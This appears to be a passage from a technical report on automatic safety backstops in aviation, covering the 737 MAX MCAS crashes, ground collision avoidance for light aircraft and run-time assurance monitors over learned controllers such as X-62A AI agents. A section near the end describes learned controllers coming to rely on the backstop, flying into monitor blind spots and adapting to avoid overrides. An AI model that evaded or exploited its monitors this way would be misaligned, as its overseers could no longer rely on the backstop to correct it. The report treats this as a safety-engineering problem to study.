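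### Should the cut-off be lower?

FAA radar data give a rough idea of how many commands a lower cut-off might produce around Washington. Between 2018 and early 2025, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 500 feet of an arriving or departing airplane 5.6 times a month on average, or about 480 times in all. One of these encounters ended in a collision. If TCAS had commanded a manoeuvre in each of them and nowhere else, it would have issued about 480 commands to prevent one collision. That is a better ratio than the rough estimate of 1,700 commands per collision prevented in Europe.

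But the software would also react to some aircraft that were going to pass further apart. Helicopters and airplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. At that rate, there would be about 33,000 encounters over the same seven years, though some would have been above the present cut-off. The case for lowering the cut-off therefore depends on how well the software can pick out the few hundred dangerous encounters. ACAS Xa should do this better than TCAS, so it makes sense to lower the cut-off when ACAS Xa replaces TCAS. A single collision is weak evidence of how often such accidents would happen.

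The limits could also differ more by type of command. The strongest reason for a cut-off is the danger of sending an aircraft towards the ground, which applies to descents, and the jet over the Potomac needed to climb. One option is to allow climb commands down to 300 feet and keep the present limits on descents. This would still cause some needless abandoned landings, and interference like that of March 2025 could then trigger them much closer to the runway.

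Some altitude limit is unavoidable, as it was for the F-16 prototype on landing. But aircraft are closest together around airports, where controllers and pilots are busiest and the earlier layers of protection are most likely to fail. The limit needs regular review as the equipment improves, and the earlier layers have to be reliable enough to work without a backup below it.

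## When automatic intervention causes the accident: the 737 MAX and rules for civil aircraft

On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, software intervened when the flight was in no danger and kept intervening while the pilots tried to counteract it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737*). Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people.

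The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a handling function rather than a collision avoidance system. It had no information about terrain or traffic, and it did not wait until the last moment to act. It was part of the Speed Trim System, which adjusts the tail while a pilot flies by hand, and it lowered the nose when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Euronews (2019) called it an anti-stall system. It matters here because it moved the controls in response to bad data, which an automatic ground collision avoidance system could also do.

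### One faulty sensor

Two surfaces at the tail of a 737 raise and lower the nose. The stabiliser is a small wing that sets the aircraft's balance, and the elevator is a hinged flap behind it that follows the control column. MCAS moved the stabiliser. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

The FAA (2020), in its final review of the aircraft, describes what happened when that sensor gave a reading that was too high:

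1. MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, pushing the nose down.
2. The pilot pressed the electric trim switch to move the stabiliser back.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again by the same amount, regardless of where it already was.

Nothing limited the total stabiliser movement the system could command, so any shortfall in the pilot's corrections accumulated. If each command moves the stabiliser by one unit and the pilot reverses only 0.7 of a unit, the stabiliser will be three units out of place after ten rounds. Eventually the crew can no longer hold the nose up with the elevator.

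Fortune (2018) reported that on the Lion Air flight, the captain's sensor read more than 20 degrees higher than the copilot's. Only the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. The trim moved more than 30 times, and the pilots repeatedly countered it. The captain's sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display a message when the two sensors disagreed, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

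An earlier crew had experienced the continuous shaking and used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, neither was recorded in the aircraft's logs, so the mechanics and the next crew did not know about them.

The design depended on a quick response from the pilots. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that they would react within three seconds, and had classed an MCAS malfunction as "major", two steps below the worst category. The official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect and did not fit that classification, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The investigators also criticised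 the crew's manual flying and teamwork, in which trainers had seen weaknesses before.

The FAA's first remedy was to order crews, nine days after the Lion Air crash, to use a revised runaway-stabiliser checklist. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months after the order. Flight recorder data showed that neither crew could manage the stabiliser together with all the other effects of the failed sensor. The crashes are good reason not to make a checklist the main safeguard, although two flights are too few to establish how often crews would fail.

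### What the redesign changed

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software.

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS used one | MCAS compares both |
| Repetition | A new command five seconds after each correction by the pilot | One command, with no other until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
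| Authority | A fixed step each time, with no limit on the total | MCAS stops while the elevator can still control the nose |
| Message that the sensors disagree | Only with an optional indicator | On every aircraft |
| Wrong stabiliser commands from a flight computer | The crew had to react in time | A monitor detects them and shuts them off |

If the sensors disagree by more than a set amount, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight, according to the training company Sassofia (2020). Little is lost, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* emphasizes that a small change would have made a wrongly triggered MCAS harmless. Comparing the sensors makes a false activation less likely, and the limits on repetition and authority leave the crew in control if one happens.

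The FAA also required, more generally, that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

### From the 737 MAX to light aircraft

LeClair and colleagues cite the FAA's review in their roadmap for bringing Auto GCAS to light aircraft. They conclude that a manufacturer must show that the system prevents collisions, and must also fully consider and minimise the risk that it causes one during otherwise safe flight.

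The roadmap covers single-engine piston aircraft that weigh up to 6,000 pounds and carry two to six passengers. It uses the standard aviation scale, which classes failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and requires more serious failures to be rarer.

| Failure | Class | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | Minor | 10⁻³ per flight hour when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains; up to 10⁻¹ in continuous low flight there |
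| Erroneous activation | Major; hazardous if it can lead to a collision | For those creating a collision risk, 10⁻⁴ per flight hour near airports and 10⁻⁵ en route |
| Failure to clear the terrain after taking control | Catastrophic | 10⁻³ |

The last limit is confusing because the roadmap sometimes expresses it per flight hour. Light aircraft hit the ground in this way perhaps once in a million hours, so even a system that never saved anyone would meet a limit of one failure per thousand flight hours. The argument makes sense only if the limit means one failure per thousand attempted rescues.

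LeClair and colleagues take their numbers from FAA guidance on TCAS. The usual limit for a hazardous failure in a light aircraft of this class is 10⁻⁵ per hour, so their proposal is ten times more lenient near airports but no more lenient en route. The largest aircraft under the same regulations must meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

To limit the damage from a fault, the roadmap calls for functional independence between Auto GCAS and the autopilot. Auto GCAS requests a manoeuvre, and the autopilot flies it within its own limits on how far and how fast the controls move. A fault in Auto GCAS can then produce a wrong turn or descent at normal rates, but it cannot drive a control surface to its stop at full speed. The aircraft can still hit a hill in a smooth descent, and LeClair and colleagues acknowledge that a single failure could become catastrophic if the pilot does not intervene in time.

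They therefore want a distinctive warning when Auto GCAS takes over, an emergency procedure in the flight manual, and a disconnect that immediately gives the pilot full manual control. On the F-16, by contrast, the pilot cannot roll the aircraft during a recovery without ending the recovery. Auto GCAS must also go into standby when its position, altitude or airspeed data become too poor.

The terrain map is harder to protect and is probably the closest equivalent to the MAX's faulty sensor. LeClair and colleagues report that nearly all the serious deficiencies first found in military systems came from map data that were wrong, corrupted or missing. Few light aircraft have a radar altimeter, which could help check the map in flight.

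Levelling off as soon as the immediate threat has passed could send the aircraft back towards the same hill and trigger another automatic recovery. The roadmap instead recommends continuing to climb on the heading at which the aircraft came clear, until the pilot takes control.

### When a fault outweighs the rescues

A limit on erroneous activations does not directly limit crashes, because most of these activations will end safely. Let $b$ be the rate of ground collisions without Auto GCAS, $r$ the share of them that still happen with it, $e$ the rate of erroneous activations and $c$ the share of those that end in a crash. Then

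$$\text{risk ratio} = r + \frac{e\,c}{b}$$

Suppose the baseline risk is 10⁻⁶ per hour and erroneous activations occur at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the proposed limit near airports. If one in 1,000 of these activations crashes the aircraft, they cause 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour and add 0.1 to the risk ratio. If one in 50 does, they add 2, and Auto GCAS would do net harm even if it prevented every crash it was designed to prevent.

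| Erroneous activations that end in a crash | Added to the ratio at 10⁻⁴ per hour | Added at 10⁻⁵ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 50 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 |

These figures are illustrative, but the baseline is about the right size. US private flying has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that Auto GCAS could prevent up to 26 percent of these accidents, or about 2.6 per million hours. With that baseline, the one-in-50 case would add about 0.8, so the system would have to prevent about 80 percent of the original crashes to break even.

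The one-in-50 case also assumes the aircraft is always near an airport. If it spends a tenth of its time there and meets the stricter limit en route, the average rate is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. With the original baseline, the addition falls from 2 to 0.38.

Nobody has measured $c$ for a light aircraft. The proposed limits apply only to activations that create a collision risk, so a share of one in 50 is quite possible. At least three crews experienced false MCAS activations, and two of them crashed. A fault should be much easier to survive if the system alerts the pilot to it and the pilot can stop it by pressing a button, but that needs testing with ordinary pilots in cloud.

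### Why four to ten seconds

Auto GCAS must also be less likely to hit the terrain than an average pilot with the same reaction time left. The rest of LeClair and colleagues' argument makes clear that they intend this test, but they word it as requiring the system's chance of avoiding the terrain to exceed the pilot's chance of crashing. Read literally, that would let a system pass if it succeeded only 11 percent of the time in a position from which one pilot in ten would crash.

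Their proposal to act with four to ten seconds left rests on their flight tests and three comparisons:

- Trained test pilots, flying a planned dive, enter the Air Force's medium-risk band at four seconds.
- TCAS allows an airline pilot, who is reasonably alert, five seconds to respond to a command.
- In a descent of 2,000 feet per minute, the standard for terrain warnings leaves the pilot four to nine seconds or more.

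None of these measures how long a disoriented private pilot needs. The F-16 team found its limit by having pilots dive until they became uncomfortable, and a similar experiment with private pilots would provide better evidence. The range is a reasonable first guess.

An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute loses about 33 feet each second, and it loses about 17 feet during a 2 g pull-up. A system that starts the recovery four to ten seconds before the last possible moment therefore does so between about 150 and 350 feet above the ground.

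The roadmap also sets an objective of at least 200 feet of clearance en route, which conflicts with the time range in shallow descents. At 500 feet per minute, an aircraft takes 24 seconds to descend 200 feet. To keep that clearance, the system must act at least 24 seconds before the last possible moment. Most pilots would still have plenty of time at that point. LeClair and colleagues criticise the terrain warning standard for a similar problem, since it requires a warning 51 seconds ahead for an aircraft in cruise descending at 250 feet per minute, but they keep the 200-foot objective. A designer would have to accept either a smaller clearance in gentle descents or more nuisance activations.

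### The flight trial

NASA had already tried its ground collision software on light aircraft, including a Cirrus SR22 and a home-built Cozy Mark IV. NASA's *Autonomous Systems* describes a version that ran on a mobile device and warned the pilot. For the roadmap, Blackbird Aerospace, the company of LeClair and colleagues, connected NASA's software to a commercially available autopilot and autothrottle. The software was a run-time assurance system, in which a monitor can replace the normal controller's commands.

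The team flew 53 sorties totalling 61.3 hours, in cruise, at 500 feet above the ground and around airports. The system avoided the terrain when the team recreated past fatal accidents, and nuisance activations were rare. But the flights exposed what LeClair and colleagues call "critical deficiencies" in the software. The roadmap refers readers to a separate technical report for details.

They also found that every activation the test pilots judged a nuisance, and every one caused by a system error, passed the test for unwanted alerts in the existing standard for terrain warnings. A manufacturer could therefore meet the standard with a system that pilots would switch off.

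The trial was far too short to test the proposed failure rates. Even if no dangerous activation had occurred in its 61.3 hours, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about one per 20 hours. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour would take about 30,000 hours with no dangerous activation, and 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation.

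### The University of Tulsa evaluation

Hook and colleagues at the University of Tulsa tested a version of the same NASA software in two ways. To measure protection, they simulated a Cessna 172 over a part of southern California that is half flat and half mountainous. One autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground from a random starting position, and a second flew the recovery when the collision software triggered it. Of 64,493 simulated flights, 49,804 led to a recovery, and 771 of those ended in a crash, giving a protection rate of 98.45 percent.

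Many of the failures happened at low speed in the mountains, where the aircraft had little power to climb. The software chose a right turn in 84 percent of recoveries. Right turns succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.6 percent for left turns. The researchers had already found that the software predicted left turns less accurately.

The failure rate of 1.55 percent is about 15 times the roadmap's limit of one in 1,000, although Hook and colleagues call the protection exceptional. The comparison is rough because the simulation deliberately included extreme situations. But other conditions made the test easier, since the aircraft always carried only a pilot and moderate fuel, and the researchers had tuned the software's predictions to match the autopilot that flew the recoveries.

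Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on how likely the pilots were to crash without the system. Suppose it takes over 1,000 times. If 50 of those pilots would otherwise have crashed, the system would cut the number of crashes to about 15. If 999 of them were about to pull up anyway, it would increase the number from one to about 15, unless they disconnected it in time.

The second test suggests that the software would mostly take over from pilots who did not need help. Hook and colleagues fed it position data from real Cessna 172 flights near Van Nuys, California, from January to April 2021. In 3,377 flight hours, it would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour. That rate is 20 times the most lenient nuisance limit in the roadmap. About 34 percent of the 8,241 flight segments would have had at least one activation.

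Most of these activations came near runways, often while pilots were practising repeated landings. The software suppressed activations inside a rectangle around each known runway, which cut the March total from 3,482 to 1,819. But pilots lining up to land often triggered it just outside the rectangle. The researchers suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of an airstrip, but this would also leave a pilot in real trouble there without protection.

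The true nuisance rate is probably lower. The researchers had to infer the aircraft's bank angle from its track, and they ignored wind. Errors in the position data caused some activations. The researchers judged that several others were warranted, on a flight where a pilot was practising emergency landings. Still, these factors are unlikely to explain a twentyfold excess.

The result does not necessarily contradict the Blackbird trial, which used a different version of the software and involved much less flying. The Tulsa simulations checked for danger only once a second, while the F-16 checks about 12 times a second. LeClair and colleagues say that once a second has historically been too slow to avoid nuisances, so faster checks might help.

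### Is the roadmap too lenient?

The best argument for leniency is that an aircraft in need of rescue is already likely to crash. A system that saves 99 out of 100 such aircraft would fail the usual standard for catastrophic failures, but refusing to certify it would leave all 100 dependent on their pilots. LeClair and colleagues warn that requiring an autopilot that can detect and stop its own most violent failures could make Auto GCAS too expensive for the small aircraft that need it most.

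This argument justifies a lenient limit on failed rescues, but not on erroneous activations, which mostly happen to aircraft in no danger. For those, LeClair and colleagues rely on the precedent of TCAS, for which the FAA tolerates false advisories at the same rates. But a pilot normally carries out a TCAS advisory, and can refuse a false one if the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground. Auto GCAS starts the manoeuvre itself, so the same rate of faults could cause more crashes.

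They also compare Auto GCAS with stall protection already available on light aircraft. If ice blocks the airspeed probe, that equipment may push the nose down to prevent a stall that is not happening. They argue that a faulty Auto GCAS command would be no more severe than this failure and probably less likely. This may be true, but after the 737 MAX, equipment that can wrongly push the nose down is an uncomfortable standard to choose.

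The most serious objection is that the roadmap relies on the pilot to disconnect the system after an erroneous activation, which is partly why it classes such an activation as major. The 737 MAX showed how badly that reliance can fail. Auto GCAS would be easier to deal with than the original MCAS, because it would alert the crew when it activated and have a single disconnect. Most pilots who experienced a false activation would also be alert, because most flying is uneventful. Even so, safety would still depend on a timely response from the crew, which the FAA ruled out for the MAX's stabiliser.

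The roadmap seems right to accept imperfect rescues but too lenient on crashes that the system causes. A direct limit on those crashes would be better. If regulators set it at a tenth of the baseline risk, or 10⁻⁷ per hour in the example, a manufacturer whose system had 10⁻⁴ erroneous activations per hour would have to show that no more than one in 1,000 of them ended in a crash. Manufacturers that could not show this would have to reduce faults or build a system that limited the harm without the pilot's help.

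LeClair and colleagues restrict their argument to equipment such as TCAS and Auto GCAS, which can return an aircraft from almost certain disaster to normal flight. They say the argument does not apply to automated or autonomous systems in general.

### Certification

The FAA has not adopted the roadmap as policy. LeClair and colleagues found no complete, accepted method for showing that an Auto GCAS on a light aircraft meets the regulations, but they think most of that method could come from existing rules. They recommend that the FAA issue dedicated guidance. Some autopilot approvals would also have to change, because they forbid use near the ground. On a Piper Cherokee, for instance, the pilot must disconnect one popular Garmin autopilot below 800 feet except on approach.

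The FAA set a precedent for letting software take over a light aircraft when it certified Garmin's emergency system, which lands the aircraft by itself. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes work on open-source ground collision avoidance software with the same priorities as the F-16 system. The software would switch itself off if it could not verify data from its orientation sensors.

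Hook and colleagues reported in March 2025 that no automatic ground collision avoidance system was available for light aircraft. It is uncertain whether any manufacturer has won approval for one since then.

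## Run-time assurance: a last-moment backstop behind a complex or learned controller

Auto GCAS uses no information about who or what is flying, so engineers can put the same arrangement behind an autopilot or a neural network. Run-time assurance is the general name for this arrangement, in which a simple monitor replaces a complex controller's commands only when they would take the system past a safety limit.

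A backstop reduces what engineers have to prove. In commercial aviation, the worst failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and no realistic amount of testing could show that for a controller that learned to fly by trial and error. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the safety proof can cover the backstop alone. The proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller.

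### From Simplex to a drone standard

The usual form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s so that operators could install new control software in a running system without staking the system's safety on it. If the new software misbehaved, an older and simpler controller took over. The same few steps repeat many times a second:

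1. The primary controller proposes a command. It may be a pilot, an autopilot or a neural network, and nobody needs to have proved it safe.
2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the system.
3. If the backup controller could still recover from there, the decision logic passes the command on.
4. If not, the decision logic sends the backup's command instead. In Auto GCAS, this is the roll to wings level and the 5 g pull-up.
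5. Once the system meets a release condition, the primary controller gets control back.

Practical systems also need checks like those that put Auto GCAS into standby. Failure monitors look for bad sensor data, and interlock monitors block an escape when it would be dangerous, such as during refuelling.

The standards body ASTM International based F3269, its standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, on the Simplex design. It allows several backups side by side, for example one each for terrain, traffic and no-fly zones. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a later edition also allows for methods that do not rely on a hard switch.

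### The condition for acting in time

It is not enough for the monitor to check that the system is within its limits now. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. Let $A$ be the set of allowed states, in which the system has broken no limit. The safe set $S$ is smaller, and contains only the states from which the backup can keep the system in $A$ indefinitely:

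$$S=\{x\in A:\ \text{the path from } x \text{ under the backup stays in } A \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}$$

If $x$ is the current state, $u$ the proposed command and $F(x,u)$ the state one cycle later, the rule is

$$\text{command sent}=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } F(x,u)\in S\\ \text{backup} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A system that starts in $S$ therefore stays in $S$. The monitor accepts a command only after checking that it leads to a state in $S$, and the backup, by definition, takes the system from any state in $S$ to a state in $S$. The argument does not depend on how the primary controller behaves, so it holds even if that controller always proposes the worst possible command.

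Software cannot simulate the backup indefinitely, but it can predict the backup's path for a limited period and check that the path ends in a condition the system can maintain. A car can stand still, but an aeroplane must keep moving, so its end point might be a circle in clear air. Longer predictions enlarge the region where the primary controller is free to operate, but they are also more sensitive to errors.

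### Braking before a wall

Suppose a vehicle is $d$ metres from a wall and approaching it at speed $v$. The backup is full braking, which slows the vehicle at $a$. With perfect information, the vehicle is in the safe set as long as

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s, with brakes that achieve 8 m/s², this is 25 metres. A real monitor has to act earlier. Let $\delta$ be the time between a measurement and the moment the brakes take hold. During that time the vehicle keeps moving, and the primary controller may be accelerating it at $p$. The brakes may achieve only $a_{\min}$, and the measured distance may be too long by $e$. The condition becomes

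$$d\ \ge\ e+v\delta+\tfrac12 p\,\delta^2+\frac{(v+p\,\delta)^2}{2a_{\min}}$$

The table adds these complications one at a time.

| What the monitor must allow for | Distance at which it must brake |
|---|---|
| Nothing: perfect information and brakes | 25 m |
| A delay of half a second | 35 m |
| Brakes that may be a quarter weaker (6 m/s²) | 43 m |
| A primary controller accelerating at 3 m/s² during the delay | 49 m |
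| A measured distance up to 2 m too long | 51 m |

The distance doubles, and the monitor has to act about 1.3 seconds earlier than a perfect one would. When the data are fresh and the brakes are sound, that is 1.3 seconds earlier than necessary. Doubling the speed to 40 m/s increases the distance added by the half-second delay from 10 metres to 20, and the distance added by the weaker brakes from 8 metres to 33. If a designer leaves these terms out, the proof does not apply to the real vehicle.

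### Switching to a backup or adjusting the command

A Simplex switch does nothing until the edge of the safe set and then applies the whole escape. If the primary controller immediately heads for the limit again, the output can flip back and forth, which wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. The alternative is to send the permitted command closest to the one proposed. Let $h$ measure the remaining margin, with $h=0$ at the edge of the safe set. The filter solves

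$$\min_u\ |u-u_{\text{proposed}}|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}+k\,h\ \ge\ 0$$

The constraint lets the margin shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out. For the wall, with perfect information, $h=2ad-v^2$, and the constraint reduces to a cap on acceleration:

$$u\ \le\ -a+\frac{k\,h}{2v}$$

With $k$ at 0.5 per second and the vehicle at 20 m/s, the two methods compare as follows.

| Distance to the wall | Adjusting filter | Switch |
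|---|---|---|
| 75 m | Allows acceleration up to 2 m/s² | No effect |
| 65 m | Allows no acceleration | No effect |
| 50 m | Requires braking at 3 m/s² | No effect |
| 25 m | Requires full braking, 8 m/s² | Full braking |

Engineers call the adjusting filter "minimally invasive", which accurately describes the size of each change, but the filter starts to interfere much sooner than the switch. A driver who always brakes hard at 30 metres would never notice the switch but would feel the filter on every approach. A larger $k$ delays the interference and makes it more abrupt, so designers can choose how close the filter comes to last-moment intervention.

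The US Air Force Test Pilot School has flown a filter of a related kind on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing experimental flight software. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it blends the pilot's command with a backup, a level 180-degree turn:

$$\text{command sent}=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta h}$$

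Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, $\lambda$ reaches one. In September 2024 the team completed 14 test points in five flights, with a human pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and outside the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded less simply than they do in the model.

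When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control moved between the pilot and the backup. The filter also activated relatively far from the floor, much as in the wall example. Taking more control from the pilot would have reduced the bobbing, but the team prioritized leaving the pilot some control.

### NASA's EVAA and the helicopter tests

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is a software framework for run-time assurance with several monitors. Each monitor checks for one hazard and has its own escape maneuver, and engineers can add or remove a monitor without verifying everything again. The ground collision software that Hook and colleagues evaluated in Tulsa belongs to the same family of software.

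Between March 2022 and October 2023, NASA and Sikorsky used a version of EVAA on two helicopters as middleware, a layer between research software and the aircraft. The research software included ACAS Xr, the collision avoidance system for rotorcraft. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) reports 23 missions and 71.7 flight hours.

For most encounters, the middleware flew both helicopters onto conflicting paths, timed to within three seconds. ACAS Xr on one helicopter received the other's position and issued a resolution advisory. The pilot flew the advisory in some runs, and in others the middleware turned it into a flight path, flew it, and updated it until the conflict ended. The middleware climbed or descended at 500 feet per minute, a third of the standard TCAS climb rate, or turned at 3 degrees per second. Pilots flew all the low-speed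 encounters by hand.

The final phase included 33 encounters with ACAS Xr. The campaign's test flights matched the simulations, with a few exceptions. Pilots rated their workload lowest when the middleware executed the advisories automatically, but there were too few runs to establish a statistical difference. Baccheschi and colleagues also tested a ground collision monitor twice, once in a shallow descent towards Long Island Sound and once against a virtual wall 3,000 feet high.

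The tests also produced examples of the delays and errors in the wall calculation. Position reports from the other helicopter sometimes arrived 10 to 45 seconds late, mostly because of a software interface error that the team later corrected. At 90 knots, a helicopter covers more than a nautical mile in 45 seconds. On one automatic approach, the helicopter was lower than the software's altitude figure and did not level off at 30 feet as planned. The crew could revert to manual control at once, and the team raised the target altitude to 100 feet. On many flights the helicopters also pitched up and down by 5 or 6 degrees about every five seconds, as the middleware kept correcting to hold its exact timing in changing winds.

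NASA's software did not have to meet the strictest safety standard, because Sikorsky's flight control system, which did meet it, served as a second backstop behind the middleware. If the research software commanded something beyond a design limit, the helicopter reverted to Sikorsky's controls.

### AI agents in a fighter

In late 2022, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force also began flying the X-62A with AI agents as the primary controller. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team added one before the agents flew. After 21 flights without dogfighting, an agent flew a dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023.

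The rules in the AI's own software were the layer of protection closest to the agent. The team sometimes changed that software within a day (Breaking Defense, 2024), which would be reckless without other protection. The next layer was a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot, according to The Air Current. The engineers left this core system unchanged when they added machine learning, which is the kind of reuse that run-time assurance is meant to allow. The safety pilots could also disengage the AI themselves.

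Edwards Air Force Base states that no pilot used the safety switch during the dogfights, and DARPA's programme manager said the same of the earlier flights. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Having no takeovers in 21 flights is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a takeover rate as high as 13 percent. The statements also cover only interventions by pilots, not how often the automatic trips disengaged an agent. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on the early flights but found some differences from the simulations.

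*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan for an earlier experiment with similar layers. A neural network would fly as wingman to another aircraft, and run-time assurance would prevent a collision. Safety trips would act as a second switch, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 under human supervision. The F-16 was one of a group of converted standard aircraft, so AI-flown fighters are no longer limited to one experimental aircraft. The following month, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that the X-62A had made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, using an infrared sensor to find the targets.

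Researchers are also applying learning to the backstop. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) keeps the traditional arrangement, with a mathematical filter over a neural network in a simulated X-62A. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses learning to avoid the ground. A learned escape might succeed where a fixed pull-up fails, but it replaces the simple, verified backup that the Simplex argument usually depends on.

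Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that keeps the guarantee by simulating each escape the learned controller proposes and accepting it only if it ends in a known safe condition. If the next proposal fails this check, the last accepted plan is still available. The guarantee then depends on the check and on the accuracy of the simulation.

### When monitors want different escapes

Monitors that each check one hazard can all classify a state as safe even when no single manoeuvre avoids every hazard. Suppose an aircraft is low over the ground with another just above it. The terrain monitor classifies the state as safe because the aircraft can climb, and the traffic monitor does the same because it can descend, but neither manoeuvre avoids both hazards. A combined system needs a safe set containing only states from which one escape manoeuvre satisfies every limit. This set is smaller than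 the overlap of the separate safe sets, so the system has to act earlier.

EVAA handles conflicts as a pilot might, by dealing with the most critical danger first and then the next. This keeps the monitors separate and easier to verify, but it can mean breaking one limit to avoid a worse danger. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also to leave its permitted airspace, EVAA may pull up first and cross the boundary. That is clearly the right choice if the boundary is arbitrary, but less clearly so if it keeps the aircraft away from a crowd or another country's air defences.

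The Air Force's Auto ICAS instead looks for one escape that avoids both ground and traffic. Hobbs and colleagues say this integrated approach gives better solutions but greatly increases cost and development time. The X-62A filter avoided much of the problem by using a level turn as its backup, which can keep the aircraft above a floor, below a ceiling and inside a boundary at once. The helicopter tests did not stress EVAA's ranking, because only one of the research programs was active at a time.

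For hazards that threaten lives, integration seems worth the cost. Ranking is adequate where one limit clearly matters less than the others.

### A controller that leans on the backstop

When a controller is trained with the backstop switched on, the backstop prevents the crashes it would otherwise learn to avoid. Unless its training penalises interventions, nothing discourages it from operating close to the limit, and the fastest route may run right along it. A fighter pilot has a reason to stay clear of the limit, because an automatic recovery ruins the attack.

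How much a controller's reliance on the backstop matters depends on how often the backstop fails. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 activations. If the controller needs it once every 1,000 hours, there will be one crash per million hours. If the controller learns to rely on it and triggers it every hour, the same backstop will allow one crash per 1,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

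Penalising each intervention during training is the obvious remedy, but the controller may learn to avoid interventions without avoiding the hazard, for example by flying where the monitor has a blind spot. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Langlois and Everitt of learning agents whose actions someone else can change. Some agents ignored the changes, while others adapted to avoid those that reduced their reward. Engineers should therefore also test the controller in simulation with the backstop off and count how often it crashes.

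### Handing control back

The simplest release rule returns control as soon as the system is back in the safe set, which can cause the flipping described earlier. Auto GCAS instead waits until the aircraft's path is clear, and other systems wait for a fixed time or for a person's approval.

A learned controller may also fly worse after being overridden. Conrad and colleagues simulated a drone crossing traffic under the control of a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running internal summary of what it has observed. During an override, the network kept updating this summary, but with the results of manoeuvres it had not chosen. After the network regained control, the drone was more likely to collide. The altered summary led to different actions, which took the drone along a different path and altered the summary further.

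The researchers then tested three designs that gave the network information about the interruption. The best reduced collisions after an interruption by 74 percent and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69 percent, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights. The simulated drone flew at constant speed in a single horizontal plane, so these percentages may not hold for real aircraft. The problem should also be limited to controllers that depend on memory, because a controller that works out each manoeuvre from the current traffic alone has no summary for an interruption to distort.

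The safety trips on the X-62A avoid this problem by handing control to a pilot. William Gray, the test pilot who wrote the handbook on time safety margin and served as one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that after a trip, things at first "still look like they're going bad" before they slowly improve. A drone has no pilot aboard to take over. If its main controller cannot be trusted after an override, a simpler verified controller can fly the rest of the route, though less efficiently.

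## Whether the principle carries over to AI agents

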